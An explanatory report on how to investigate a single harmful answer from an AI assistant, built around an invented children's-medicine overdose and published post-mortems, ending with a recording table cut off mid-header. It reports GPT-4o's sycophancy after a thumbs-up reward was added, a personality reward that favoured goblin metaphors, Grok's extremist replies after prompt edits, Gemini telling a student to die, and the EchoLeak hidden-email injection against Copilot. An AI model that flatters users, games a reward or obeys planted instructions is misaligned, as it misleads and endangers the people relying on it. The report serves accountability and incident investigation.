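# Investigating a single harmful answer from a consumer AI product

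## What a one-off failure is and how an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out small tasks in ordinary language. Most assistants run on a large language model, a statistical system that computes which piece of text is likely to follow a given stretch of text. Sometimes an assistant gives a harmful answer, such as the wrong dose of a medicine. A one-off failure is a harmful answer that people have seen once, with no known pattern of similar ones. The term describes only what observers know, because the same thing may have happened to other people who never noticed or complained. A second report can turn a one-off failure into the first known case of a pattern.

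The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm, for example to someone's health. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Neither definition requires a malfunction. If an assistant gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine for a child, the event is a hazard if the parent spots the error in time and an incident if the dose makes the child ill. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) builds on both definitions.

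People now ask these products many important questions. By mid-2025 they were sending OpenAI's ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article on *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI reports 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). More than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages concern healthcare, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), and in the United States seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, when a doctor is hard to reach.

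Two kinds of company may be involved in producing an answer. The provider makes the model and usually runs it, and the deployer builds the model into a product that consumers use. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, while a phone maker that rents its model from another firm is only a deployer.

### An invented case: the children's medicine

The following case is fictional. One evening a parent asks the assistant on a phone how much of a liquid children's medicine to give. The parent's bottle contains 90 milligrams of the drug per millilitre, and the right dose for this child is 180 milligrams, or 2 millilitres. The assistant searches the web and retrieves a page about another product of the same brand. That product is one third as strong, at 30 milligrams per millilitre, so the right dose of it would be 6 millilitres. The assistant answers 6 millilitres. The parent gives that amount, so the child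 swallows 540 milligrams, three times the right dose, and spends two nights in hospital before recovering. The next morning the parent types the same question again and gets the right answer.

The phone maker is the deployer here, and a separate company is the provider. The three possible causes are the web page, a server fault, and an unlucky random draw while the software was producing the text.

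This mix-up is older than AI assistants. The FDA's *Over-the-Counter Pediatric Oral Liquid Drug Products Containing Acetaminophen* (2015), guidance from the US medicines regulator, traces some overdoses of acetaminophen (paracetamol) to confusion between concentrated drops with 80 milligrams in 0.8 millilitres and a liquid with 160 milligrams in 5 millilitres. The drops are about three times as strong. MDedge's *FDA New Acetaminophen Formula May Confuse Parents* quotes an FDA official who warned of an error in the same direction as the invented one. If a doctor prescribes 5 millilitres of the weaker liquid and the parents give 5 millilitres of the stronger, the overdose could kill over a course of treatment.

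### The path of an answer

Before the model computes anything, other software prepares the assembled context, which is everything the model receives for one answer: the system prompt (standing instructions from the provider or deployer), the conversation so far, any stored memory about the user, retrieved pages and other tool results. Users see little of it. Pan and Li (2025) note in *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* that some chatbots insert a large amount of hidden text, so the prompt is longer than it appears.

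Several things can go wrong at this stage. A system prompt may contain a bad instruction, as when an edit in May 2025 led xAI's Grok chatbot to bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues also list unavailable tools, web pages with false or unclear content, and pages in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The scaffolding, their word for the code that connects the model to users and tools, can fail too. In the medicine case, the software supplied the wrong page at this stage. If it had found the right page but cut it off before the line that gives the strength, the effect would have been the same and the error less visible.

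The request then has to reach a machine. *CEMA-Router* (2026) describes model routing as choosing which model or provider will handle a request before any processing begins, and notes that most published routers weigh answer quality against cost. If a provider runs many copies of a model, a load balancer picks one, often the least busy. A dosing question is short and looks easy, so a router might send it to a cheaper model that handles units less reliably. The question might also be sent to the one machine with a faulty chip or an outdated configuration, and in either case the parent would see no difference on the screen.

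On that machine the request joins a batch, a group of requests from different users that the processor handles together to save time and money. With continuous batching, a common technique, the software re-forms the group after every round of computation, replacing finished requests with waiting ones. It can also remove a half-finished request to free memory and resume it later. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for better mathematics in this field, describes this as "coupling the fates of concurrent requests in complex ways". Pan and Li state that batching works only if each request keeps its own intermediate results. If a bug broke that condition, a stranger's conversation could affect the calculation of the child's dose.

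The model itself runs only at this point. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and each layer of the network adjusts every list based on the tokens before it. This is how "30 mg per mL" on a web page can affect a digit in the answer. From the last list, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. Most errors at this stage originate in training, which set the numbers inside the model long before the parent typed anything. The model may reproduce a false fact, or it may tend to copy a figure from a retrieved page when the page concerns a different product. Such errors can reach the user even when the server is working correctly.

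The software turns these probabilities into text by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to its probability. A number called the seed fixes the random choices. Suppose that after the word "Give" the token "2" has a probability of 0.97, "6" has 0.02 and "1" has 0.01. Plain sampling would then yield 6 millilitres in one answer out of fifty, on average.

Pan and Li describe several ways to change those odds. Greedy selection always takes the most probable token, which would be "2" every time, though text produced this way can read unnaturally. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, so with k set to 2, the wrong "6" can still be drawn. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, only "2" is kept. Temperature divides all the scores before softmax, and at a temperature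 of 0.5 the chance of "6" falls from 1 in 50 to roughly 1 in 2,350. The parent cannot see the settings that determine whether chance could have produced the overdose.

The model adds the new token to the context and runs the computation again to produce the next one. If an unlucky draw produces "6", every later token depends on a text that contains it, and the rest of the answer may well explain, fluently and reassuringly, how to measure out 6 millilitres.

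Other programs may check the text before or while it reaches the user. Ezell and colleagues mention classifiers, other guardrails, and the use of a second language model to evaluate the first one's response. Such filters can catch abuse or instructions for making weapons. But a polite answer that says "6 mL" differs from the correct answer by one digit, and a filter that has no correct strength to compare it with will let it through. Many products also stream tokens to the screen as they are generated, so a check that needs the complete answer may finish after the parent has read the number. Finally, software converts the tokens back into text and displays it, and a formatting bug that dropped a decimal point would look to the parent exactly like a model error.

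The serving stack is the software and hardware that run the model and pass its output to the user. One possible cause in the medicine case is a "server fault", meaning a fault anywhere in this stack.

### Three questions in one

When the parent asks why it happened, the question includes three others: what the system did, why it did it, and who or what is responsible. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a proposal for investigating AI systems after an incident, distinguishes these three questions.

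Investigators can use records, if they exist, to establish what the system did, including whether the assistant retrieved the page about the weaker product and which version of the model produced the answer, on which machine and with what settings. To find out what made the system do it, they have to compare the event with something that did not happen, such as the answer the same model would have given with the right page in its context. Responsibility depends on the duties each party had. The publisher of the page, the phone maker, the provider and the parent, who had a label to read, might each bear some of it. How much each bears depends on law and contracts as well as on logs.

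Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A log can show that the page was in the context without showing whether it affected the answer. Even if an investigator shows that it did, the phone maker may still be the one at fault, because it let its assistant answer dosing questions from an open web search. A finding of "chance" does not clear everyone either, because an engineer chose the sampling settings that allowed "6" to be picked.

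Ezell and colleagues look for a chain of causes behind a system's failure. System factors, such as training, the system prompt and scaffolding, make a failure possible. Contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the available information, trigger it. Cognitive errors, the causes closest to the harm, are visible flaws in how the system takes in information, interprets it, chooses an action and carries it out. They add that the term implies no human-like mental state. In the overdose case, a possible chain is that nothing in the system prompt required a check of the product's strength, the search returned the wrong page, and the model's output treated two products of one brand as the same. Sampling may then have turned a possible error into an actual one.

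The three possible causes can therefore combine. If "6" had a probability of 1 in 50 with the wrong page in the context, and almost none without it, the overdose required both the wrong page and the random selection of "6". A server fault could also have contributed if it made the search component return the wrong page.

A model can produce a harmful output while functioning normally, even if nobody attacked it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this possibility, which people looking for a culprit easily forget, alongside attacks such as poisoned training data. They see the main difficulty as telling apart causes that may look alike from outside.

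### Why a single failure is hard to investigate

A product that gives a hundred million answers a day and fails once in a million answers would produce about a hundred failures a day. The failure rate is only an illustration, but the volume is realistic. Health questions to ChatGPT alone would exceed it, since five percent of 2.5 billion daily messages is 125 million.

At the same rate, a single user is unlikely to see the failure again. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, a parent who repeats the question ten times has about one chance in 100,000 of seeing the failure again, and would have to ask about 690,000 times for an even chance. Testing before release is also unlikely to find such a failure. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of questions (Jones, Tong and colleagues,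 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*), and a test of a thousand questions has about one chance in 1,000 of revealing a one-in-a-million failure.

But an average rate can mislead. Jones and colleagues give every question its own failure probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to that question shows the failure. For a set of questions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A hundred failures a day could mean that each of the hundred million questions fails once in a million tries, or that 200 questions fail half the time and the rest never do. Repeating a failed question would almost never reproduce the failure in the first case, but would usually reproduce it within a few tries in the second.

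The experiments of Jones and colleagues point towards the second, since they found that the risk often comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities. They used this to forecast the risk for 90,000 questions from a sample of 900, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. The questions were machine-written attempts to obtain instructions for dangerous substances, and the results may not hold for a parent's question about a dose. Sampling many answers to every question takes a lot of computation, so most of the experiments instead used the probability that the model assigned to one specific harmful answer, or to a keyword in it. Forecasts of this kind also estimate only how often failures occur, so an investigator cannot use them to find the cause of a particular failure.

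Investigators need to estimate how likely the exact context behind the harmful answer was to produce a failure. The parent's second attempt is weak evidence about that probability. By the next morning, the search may have returned a different page, or the request may have gone to a healthy machine. Even with an identical context, random sampling could have produced a different answer. The correct answer the parent received at breakfast therefore doesn't rule out any of the three possible causes.

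Investigators have more evidence when a failure recurs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun invented the example of a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product for several weeks, where even an outside regulator can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic. The medicine case, by contrast, involves only one answer. To measure how often that answer would appear, an investigator needs the original context, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that this usually disappears with the request unless someone has logged it.

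## Causes that published investigations have found

After a run of bad answers, a provider sometimes publishes a post-mortem explaining what went wrong and how its engineers found out. Most of what outsiders know about why assistants fail comes from these accounts. The provider's own employees usually write them, and outsiders can rarely check them.

### Faults in the serving stack

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began answering users with nonsensical strings of words. Timestamps on OpenAI's public incident page, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), show that staff identified the problem seven minutes after they opened the investigation. Normal service returned within about seven and a half hours, and the company published the cause the following day. A change meant to improve the user experience had introduced a bug in the step that picks the numbers that stand for tokens. The inference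 kernels, small programs that do the model's arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), gave wrong results in certain GPU configurations. OpenAI did not say on the page which record led its engineers to the cause. Seven minutes is hardly enough to study conversations, so they may well have started from a list of that day's changes.

In the summer of 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers, and the company needed weeks to find the causes. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), it attributed the complaints to three bugs that overlapped in time. The first bug, which began on 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change began to misroute many more. The share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31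 August. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's cloud service, the misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests never rose above 0.18 percent.

The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. A user who doubts an answer and asks again in the same conversation may therefore get the second answer from that server too.

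The second bug came from a bad configuration on servers that use Google's AI chips, called TPUs. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, and some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. Engineers introduced it on 25 August and reversed it on 2 September.

The third bug could make the most probable token disappear from the list of candidates. In December 2024 engineers saw this happen occasionally at a temperature of zero and added a workaround. They later traced it to a mismatch in numerical precision. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens as most probable. In late August 2025 the engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the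 top tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results.

A fault of this kind could produce the overdose without a visible sign of a breakdown. In the earlier illustration, if "2" drops out and the software rescales the remaining probabilities, the probability of "6" rises from 0.02 to two thirds. The parent would read a fluent but wrong answer, even though the model's own probabilities were right.

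Anthropic did not open its investigation until late August because the early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Its tests did not show the decline that users described. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change made that day. The third bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running, and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Engineers were unable to reproduce it in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

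Privacy controls also slowed the work by limiting when engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. The programmer Willison, in his blog post *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that this "prevents engineers from examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs". Anthropic thanked users on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped it find and isolate the bugs.

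Anthropic had faced similar complaints in April 2024. Jason D. Clinton, who worked there, replied that the model file never changes after launch and that every server loads the same file and runs the same software (quoted in Willison, 2024). That may have been true at the time, but the 2025 bugs degraded answers without any change to the model file. An investigator who has confirmed that the right model was running therefore still has to rule out server faults.

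### Changed instructions and settings

In May 2025 xAI's Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies on the social network X. One user had only asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then said, in a statement printed by VentureBeat, that somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process, as Neowin reported, and xAI did not say who had made it. xAI presumably got the time from a log of edits to the prompt.

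Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and when The Decoder (2025) reported on this, xAI had not clarified whether the same edit was responsible. Investigators can easily blame a known fault for every bad answer given around the same time, including answers it did not cause.

Two months later, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". After investigating, xAI blamed an update to the code around the model that had restored outdated instructions at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. The company noticed the replies the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before the bot went offline, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The old instructions led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company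 xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

The most detailed account of this type dates from April 2026 and again concerns Claude Code. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company described three changes to the software around the model:

- On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering. Users found the tool less intelligent, and the company restored the old default on 7 April.
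- On 26 March it shipped a change that should have deleted old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, the software deleted it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final responses to 100 words. Coding quality fell, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

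The engineers started looking into complaints in early March, but at first neither their own use of the product nor their tests reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard for staff to reproduce, and confirming its cause took more than a week. The engineers found the harmful prompt line by ablation, removing parts of the prompt one at a time and measuring what changed. One test in a broader set then showed a drop of 3 percent. A drop that small shows up only over many tasks, so a programmer who got one bad answer that week might have got it under the old prompt too.

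Anthropic credited users who had submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's responses, and LeadDev quoted a technology executive who pointed out that the post-mortem came roughly seven weeks after the first change.

The parcel company DPD deployed a customer-service chatbot and switched it off in January 2024 after it swore at a customer and wrote poems criticising the firm. OECD's *DPD AI Chatbot Disabled After Swearing and Criticism*, a machine-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor, attributes the failure to a software update. The customer, who was trying to trace a missing parcel, had also been testing the bot's limits, and the summary does not separate the effect of this testing from that of the update.

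### Side effects of training

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, user feedback and early usage data had made the problem clear. Staff edited the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

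OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes highly scored answers more likely. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main score that kept sycophancy in check. It called this an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". Restoring the old version tied the behaviour to the update but could not show which of the changes were responsible.

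The emergency edit to the system prompt also reduced much of the harm, even though the fault lay in training. If changing one part of a system reduces a problem, that is therefore only weak evidence that the fault was in that part.

OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and a small group of trial users had liked the model, but none of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

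OpenAI took months to explain why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that a first check, after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent, which did not seem especially alarming. A few months later, the company compared groups of users. Responses to people who had selected an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", almost 80 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

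Counts across users pointed to the training for the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then used training records to compare answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined, the reward designed to encourage a nerdy style tended to favour the answers with creatures. The habit had also spread to answers given without the Nerdy setting, where it increased at nearly the same relative rate during training.

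### Gemini's message to a student

In November 2024, a 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini for homework about the challenges facing ageing adults. In a one-off failure, the chatbot generated a reply that called him "a burden on society" and ended with "Please die. Please."

CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quoted Google as saying that "large language models can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. Google added that the response had violated its policies and that "we've taken action to prevent similar outputs from occurring". Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* quoted a separate statement on X, in which Google said that the message "appears to be an isolated incident specific to this conversation" and that the company was working to stop the conversation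 from being shared further or continued while it investigated. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'* reported that Google had found no sign of a systemic problem and could not rule out a malicious attempt to elicit the reply.

None of these statements gives a cause. "Isolated" describes how often something happened. "Non-sensical" poorly describes a grammatical message that addressed its reader directly, and would have fit the word strings ChatGPT produced in February 2024 far better. The preventive action could have been a filter, which a company can install without knowing why the text appeared. The AI Incident Database entry *Google's Gemini Allegedly Generates Threatening Response in Routine Query* also describes the event without explaining it.

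Information Age reported that the student's sister had posted screenshots and a link to the conversation on Reddit. With little other evidence, people guessed that the cause was a planted prompt, an edited chat or text drawn from a Google Docs file. MSPoweruser's *Shocking Google Gemini response tells user to die* collected these guesses, none of which were confirmed. A shared conversation shows what the user and the chatbot wrote, but not the hidden parts of the assembled context or which machine handled the request. Once Google disabled the link, outsiders would lose access to the shared conversation too.

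### Why many failures are easier to explain than one

Apart from DPD's chatbot, every explained case above involved many users. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a certain odd word (an invented baseline), and that the rate then rises by 175 percent, as it did for "goblin". In 100,000 answers, an analyst would expect about 100 cases before the change and 275 after it. Chance usually moves a count of 100 by about 10 either way, so it would not explain the rise. The analyst could then find when the rise began and which users it affected. An analyst with only one answer containing the word could not calculate a rate, find a starting date or compare groups of users.

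Recent changes probably mattered in several of these cases, and an investigator of a single failure can still read the list of them. But a large provider makes changes all the time. If it makes ten a day, any harmful answer follows ten changes made in the previous 24 hours, and the investigator cannot tell from the date alone which one mattered, if any did. Anthropic missed the connection in August 2025 even though it had a surge of complaints to compare against its changes. So it makes sense to search first for similar answers that nobody reported. In the medicine case, the provider could look for other dosing answers that drew on the same web page or came from the same server.

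The published cases are also a biased sample. Companies write post-mortems when many customers have noticed a sudden decline, which usually follows a recent change. An error that a model has made once in a million answers since its launch causes no surge of complaints and gets no post-mortem. The published cases are therefore a poor guide to how common each cause is among one-off failures, where old weaknesses of the model and chance are probably more common.

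### A working list of candidate causes

Investigators can turn these cases into a list of hypotheses by sorting the causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Ezell and colleagues don't present their list of system factors as complete, and the ChatGPT failure of 2024 and the Claude bugs of 2025 show that it should also include faults in the serving stack.

Contextual factors appear less often in the post-mortems, though Google has dealt with at least one. After its AI recommended eating "at least one small rock per day", Google limited satirical and humour sites in its health overviews, according to CBS News. That change suggests the retrieved pages were at fault.

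Cognitive errors are the hardest group of causes to establish from outside. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Although the trigger was known, there was not enough public information to determine whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. An investigator who finds a cognitive error still has to look for the factors behind it.

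The last group in the table covers cases in which no component broke, such as bad answers that random sampling happened to produce. A company can also choose a setting that makes some answers worse, as Anthropic did when it lowered the reasoning effort to save time. The explanation that nothing broke needs evidence like any other, and an investigator should not adopt it merely because they found no fault.

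| Group | Candidate cause | How it could lead to the answer "6 millilitres" |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, feedback or learning methods | Training left the model with a tendency to copy figures from pages about similar products |
| | System prompt | A wrong, outdated or missing instruction let the assistant give a dose without checking the strength |
| | Scaffolding | The software cut off the page or dropped an earlier message that gave the strength |
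| | Serving stack | A routing, configuration or arithmetic fault removed "2" from the candidate tokens |
| Contextual factors | Task | The parent named the brand but not the strength |
| | Tools | The search tool failed to find the page for the right product |
| | Information | The retrieved page was false, outdated or about the weaker product |
| | Hostile input | Someone had hidden instructions in the page |
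| Cognitive errors | Observation | The model overlooked the strength given in its context |
| | Understanding | The model treated two products of one brand as the same |
| | Decision-making | The model gave a dose when it should have asked for the strength |
| | Action execution | The model identified the right product but miscalculated the volume |
| No malfunction | Chance | Sampling drew "6" although "2" was far more probable |
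| | Deliberate design | The deployer accepted a higher risk of error in exchange for speed or lower cost |

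## What to record for each answer

An investigator can test a possible cause only with data saved when the assistant answered. The answer record is the data a company keeps about how its system produced one answer. It has no common format. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for holding language-model applications accountable, describes a still-emerging practice of saving the model version, prompt, retrieved material and configuration behind each output. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of how developers document language models and their data, reports that machine-learning projects log most during training and least in deployment, where a one-off failure happens.

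### Why the chat history is not enough

The parent in the medicine case can show an investigator a chat in which the assistant recommends 6 millilitres. Any of the three suspected causes could have produced that answer, and the chat doesn't show which page was retrieved, which machine was used, or how likely the model was to generate "6".

The question the model received may also differ from the one the user typed. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examines LM Studio, a program for running language models on a home computer. Its saved chats contain what the user typed, but a template adds formatting to that text, and can change it, before the model receives it. The final version appears only in a live log, which the program discards unless the user redirects it to a file. A template bug could therefore spoil an answer without leaving any sign in the saved chat.

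Public documentation can't replace a missing record. A model card, the description that a company publishes with a model, covers the model as released, and *LAAF* points out that later fine-tuning, retrieval changes or prompt updates may have altered the deployed system. Asking the question again can't replace the record either, because providers keep changing their systems. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) calls running it again "a new experiment, not a reproduction" in *NovaFabric*, a technical report on a recorder for AI agents.

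### The fields and the causes they help to test

Ezell and colleagues match each kind of information to the causes it can help identify. User prompts and outside information such as web pages can help identify contextual factors, and system prompts and scaffolding logs can help identify system factors. Reasoning traces, the model's responses, and metadata such as timestamps can help with every group of causes, including cognitive errors. Ezell and colleagues also list the seed, model version and temperature, mainly to help reconstruct an incident.

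Their table has no row for the server hardware or the batch. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on measuring how models run, Verma (2026) lists fields down to the version of the graphics driver. Verma wrote for researchers who evaluate models, and so assumes they can choose the questions and repeat the run. The following table combines both lists and adds the fields a consumer product needs.

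| Field | What to store | What an investigator can test with it |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled context | The exact tokens sent to the model, after templating | Whether the strength was missing, cut off, or present but overlooked |
| Retrieved pages | Full text at that moment, address, time, and the label the answer uses to cite each page | Whether a page was false, outdated, hostile or about the wrong product |
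| Memory entries | The text of each entry and its date | Whether an old note about the user misled the model |
| Tool calls | Query, raw result, errors and tool version | Whether the search tool failed or received a bad query |
| Reasoning trace | The text the model generated before its answer | Which cognitive error is likely |
| Output tokens | Each token, its probability and those of its closest rivals | Whether the wrong figure was a likely choice or a rare one |
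| Filter results | Scores, thresholds, filter version and time | Whether a filter passed the answer, ran too late or never ran |
| Sampling settings | Seed, temperature, top-k, nucleus threshold, length limit and reason for stopping | Whether chance could have produced the answer, or a limit cut it short |
| Hashes | Fingerprints of the model, tokenizer, template and system prompt | Whether the wrong model or an edited instruction was in use |
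| Serving stack | Server, hardware, software versions, numerical precision, cache state and batch | Whether other answers from the same machine or software also went wrong |
| Displayed text | What the app showed on the screen | Whether a formatting fault changed the answer |

The record should include the full context as a single sequence, as the model received it. If a company stores the system prompt, the chat and the web page separately, an investigator has to reassemble them with exactly the code that was running when the model answered. Slightly newer code might keep a line that the old code cut off, and then the reconstruction would not show the fault.

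The record needs to include the text of any web page the assistant used, because web pages change too. A publisher who learns of an overdose may correct the page the next day. Storing only a hash of the page is not enough. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and any change to the file gives a different hash. An investigator can use it to prove that a copy found elsewhere is identical to the page the assistant used, but cannot use it to restore the page if no copy survives.

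The record also needs a link between each citation in the answer and the page behind it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, gave two language models the logs of a simulated banking assistant and asked which stored record each citation, a short label such as "in-3", referred to. In 28 of the 64 cases, the only way to establish this was with a table matching labels to records. Without the table, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, still named a source in 26 of the 28. It was right 22 times, though nothing in the log supported those answers, and wrong four times, which would have misled an investigator relying on it. With the table, it gave correct and supported answers in 24 of the 28. A simple matching program made no errors with or without the table, because it declined to answer whenever the link was missing.

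Experts disagree about whether to record the reasoning trace. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, deliberately left it out of their recorder for AI agents. They argue that traces vary between providers and versions, that they raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log them. The case for keeping the trace is strong when the harmful answer is a wrong dose. A line such as "the page gives 30 mg per mL, so 6 mL" would lead an investigator to the page within minutes, though whether the trace can be believed is a separate problem.

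The record should include the length limit and the reason the answer stopped, because a low limit can cut an answer short. Verma tested one model on 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of its answers. With a limit of 256 tokens, the software cut off 59.2 percent of the answers and the model scored 51.55 percent. At 1,024 tokens it scored 93.18 percent. A dosing answer could lose its last sentence in the same way, which might have been an instruction to the parent to check the strength on the bottle.

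Names are a weak way to identify a model or a piece of software, because a label such as "latest" may refer to a different file next week. Verma recommends recording hashes and fixed version numbers, with an automatic check that rejects any record using a changeable label. Verma also found that changing only the attention backend, the code that computes how each token draws on earlier ones, changed the generated text for 39 to 55 percent of prompts. Different wording isn't necessarily worse, but in an answer about dosing, a single changed token could change the dose.

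The record needs to show which requests the processor actually handled together, and the phrase "continuous batching" in a configuration file doesn't show this. Verma advises keeping a trace of the batches when someone may need to investigate unstable output. A server could do this with little overhead by logging when each request joins and leaves a batch, using identifiers instead of other people's text.

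### Separating the three suspects in the medicine case

If the provider kept all these fields, the investigator first looks at the retrieved page and the assembled context. If the page about the weaker product isn't there, it is ruled out as the cause. If it is there, the tool log shows what the assistant searched for. A query that named only the brand suggests that the cause was the wording of the question or the software that wrote the query. A precise query that returned the wrong product suggests that the cause was the search tool.

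The next item to record is the set of probabilities at the position where the answer says "6". If "6" had a probability of 0.95, chance is a poor explanation, because almost every answer from that context would have contained the same error. The page is then the main suspected cause. If "6" had a probability of only 0.02 and "2" had 0.97, the overdose appeared because the model sampled an unlikely token.

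The seed lets an investigator check that draw. A simple sampling method lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, then picks the token whose stretch contains a random number. Here "2" takes the stretch from 0 to 0.97, "6" the stretch from 0.97 to 0.99, and "1" the rest. An investigator with the seed and the sampling code can recompute the random number. If it was 0.982, the software correctly picked "6". If it was 0.40, the software should have picked "2", so the step that selects tokens was faulty, as it was when ChatGPT produced nonsense in February 2024.

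The provider should also save the probabilities both before and after the software narrows down the candidate tokens. One of the Claude bugs could remove the most probable token from the list. If it removed "2", the remaining candidates would be "6" with a probability of two thirds and "1" with one third. If the provider saved only these later probabilities, "6" would look like the model's most probable token, and the investigator would wrongly blame the model or the page.

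This check would miss a server fault in which a defective chip distorts the model's calculations before any probabilities exist. Such a fault could make "6" the most probable output, just as the page might. The investigator needs the server's identifier to tell these two explanations apart. Other strange answers from the same machine that evening would point to the chip, and running the stored context on a healthy machine would be a further test.

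All the fields for an answer should share one identifier, because several causes may have combined to produce it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also raises this possibility. If the search team, the model provider and the phone maker each log the answer under a different number, investigators may be unable to tell which search belonged to which answer.

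### Three levels of record and what they cost

A company can keep only the transcript, the transcript with its configuration, or a full replay record. The middle level resembles what Verma calls a manifest, which identifies the model, software and settings so that someone can audit a result or recreate the conditions. A full replay record adds the prompts, outputs, random states, traces of batches and caches, and a copy of the software environment. It gives the best chance of reproducing an answer exactly, though Verma warns that the random seed is "necessary but insufficient" for that.

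If a product gives a billion answers a day, each with a context of 10,000 tokens stored at 4 bytes per token, each context takes 40 kilobytes (KB). Storing all of them takes 40 terabytes (TB) a day, or 1.2 petabytes (PB) for 30 days. Adding a 1 KB configuration record for each answer takes another 1 TB a day. Each record has room for ten 32-byte hashes, the seed, the settings and the identifiers of the server and batch.

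The probabilities can take as much space as the context. If the model generates 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and the provider saves five 8-byte candidates for each, that adds another 40 KB. Saving a 2-byte score for every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 would be impractical, because it would take 200 MB per answer, or 200 PB a day.

The table assumes that the visible question and answer together come to 500 tokens.

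| Level | Size per answer | Per day | For 30 days | Use in the medicine case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
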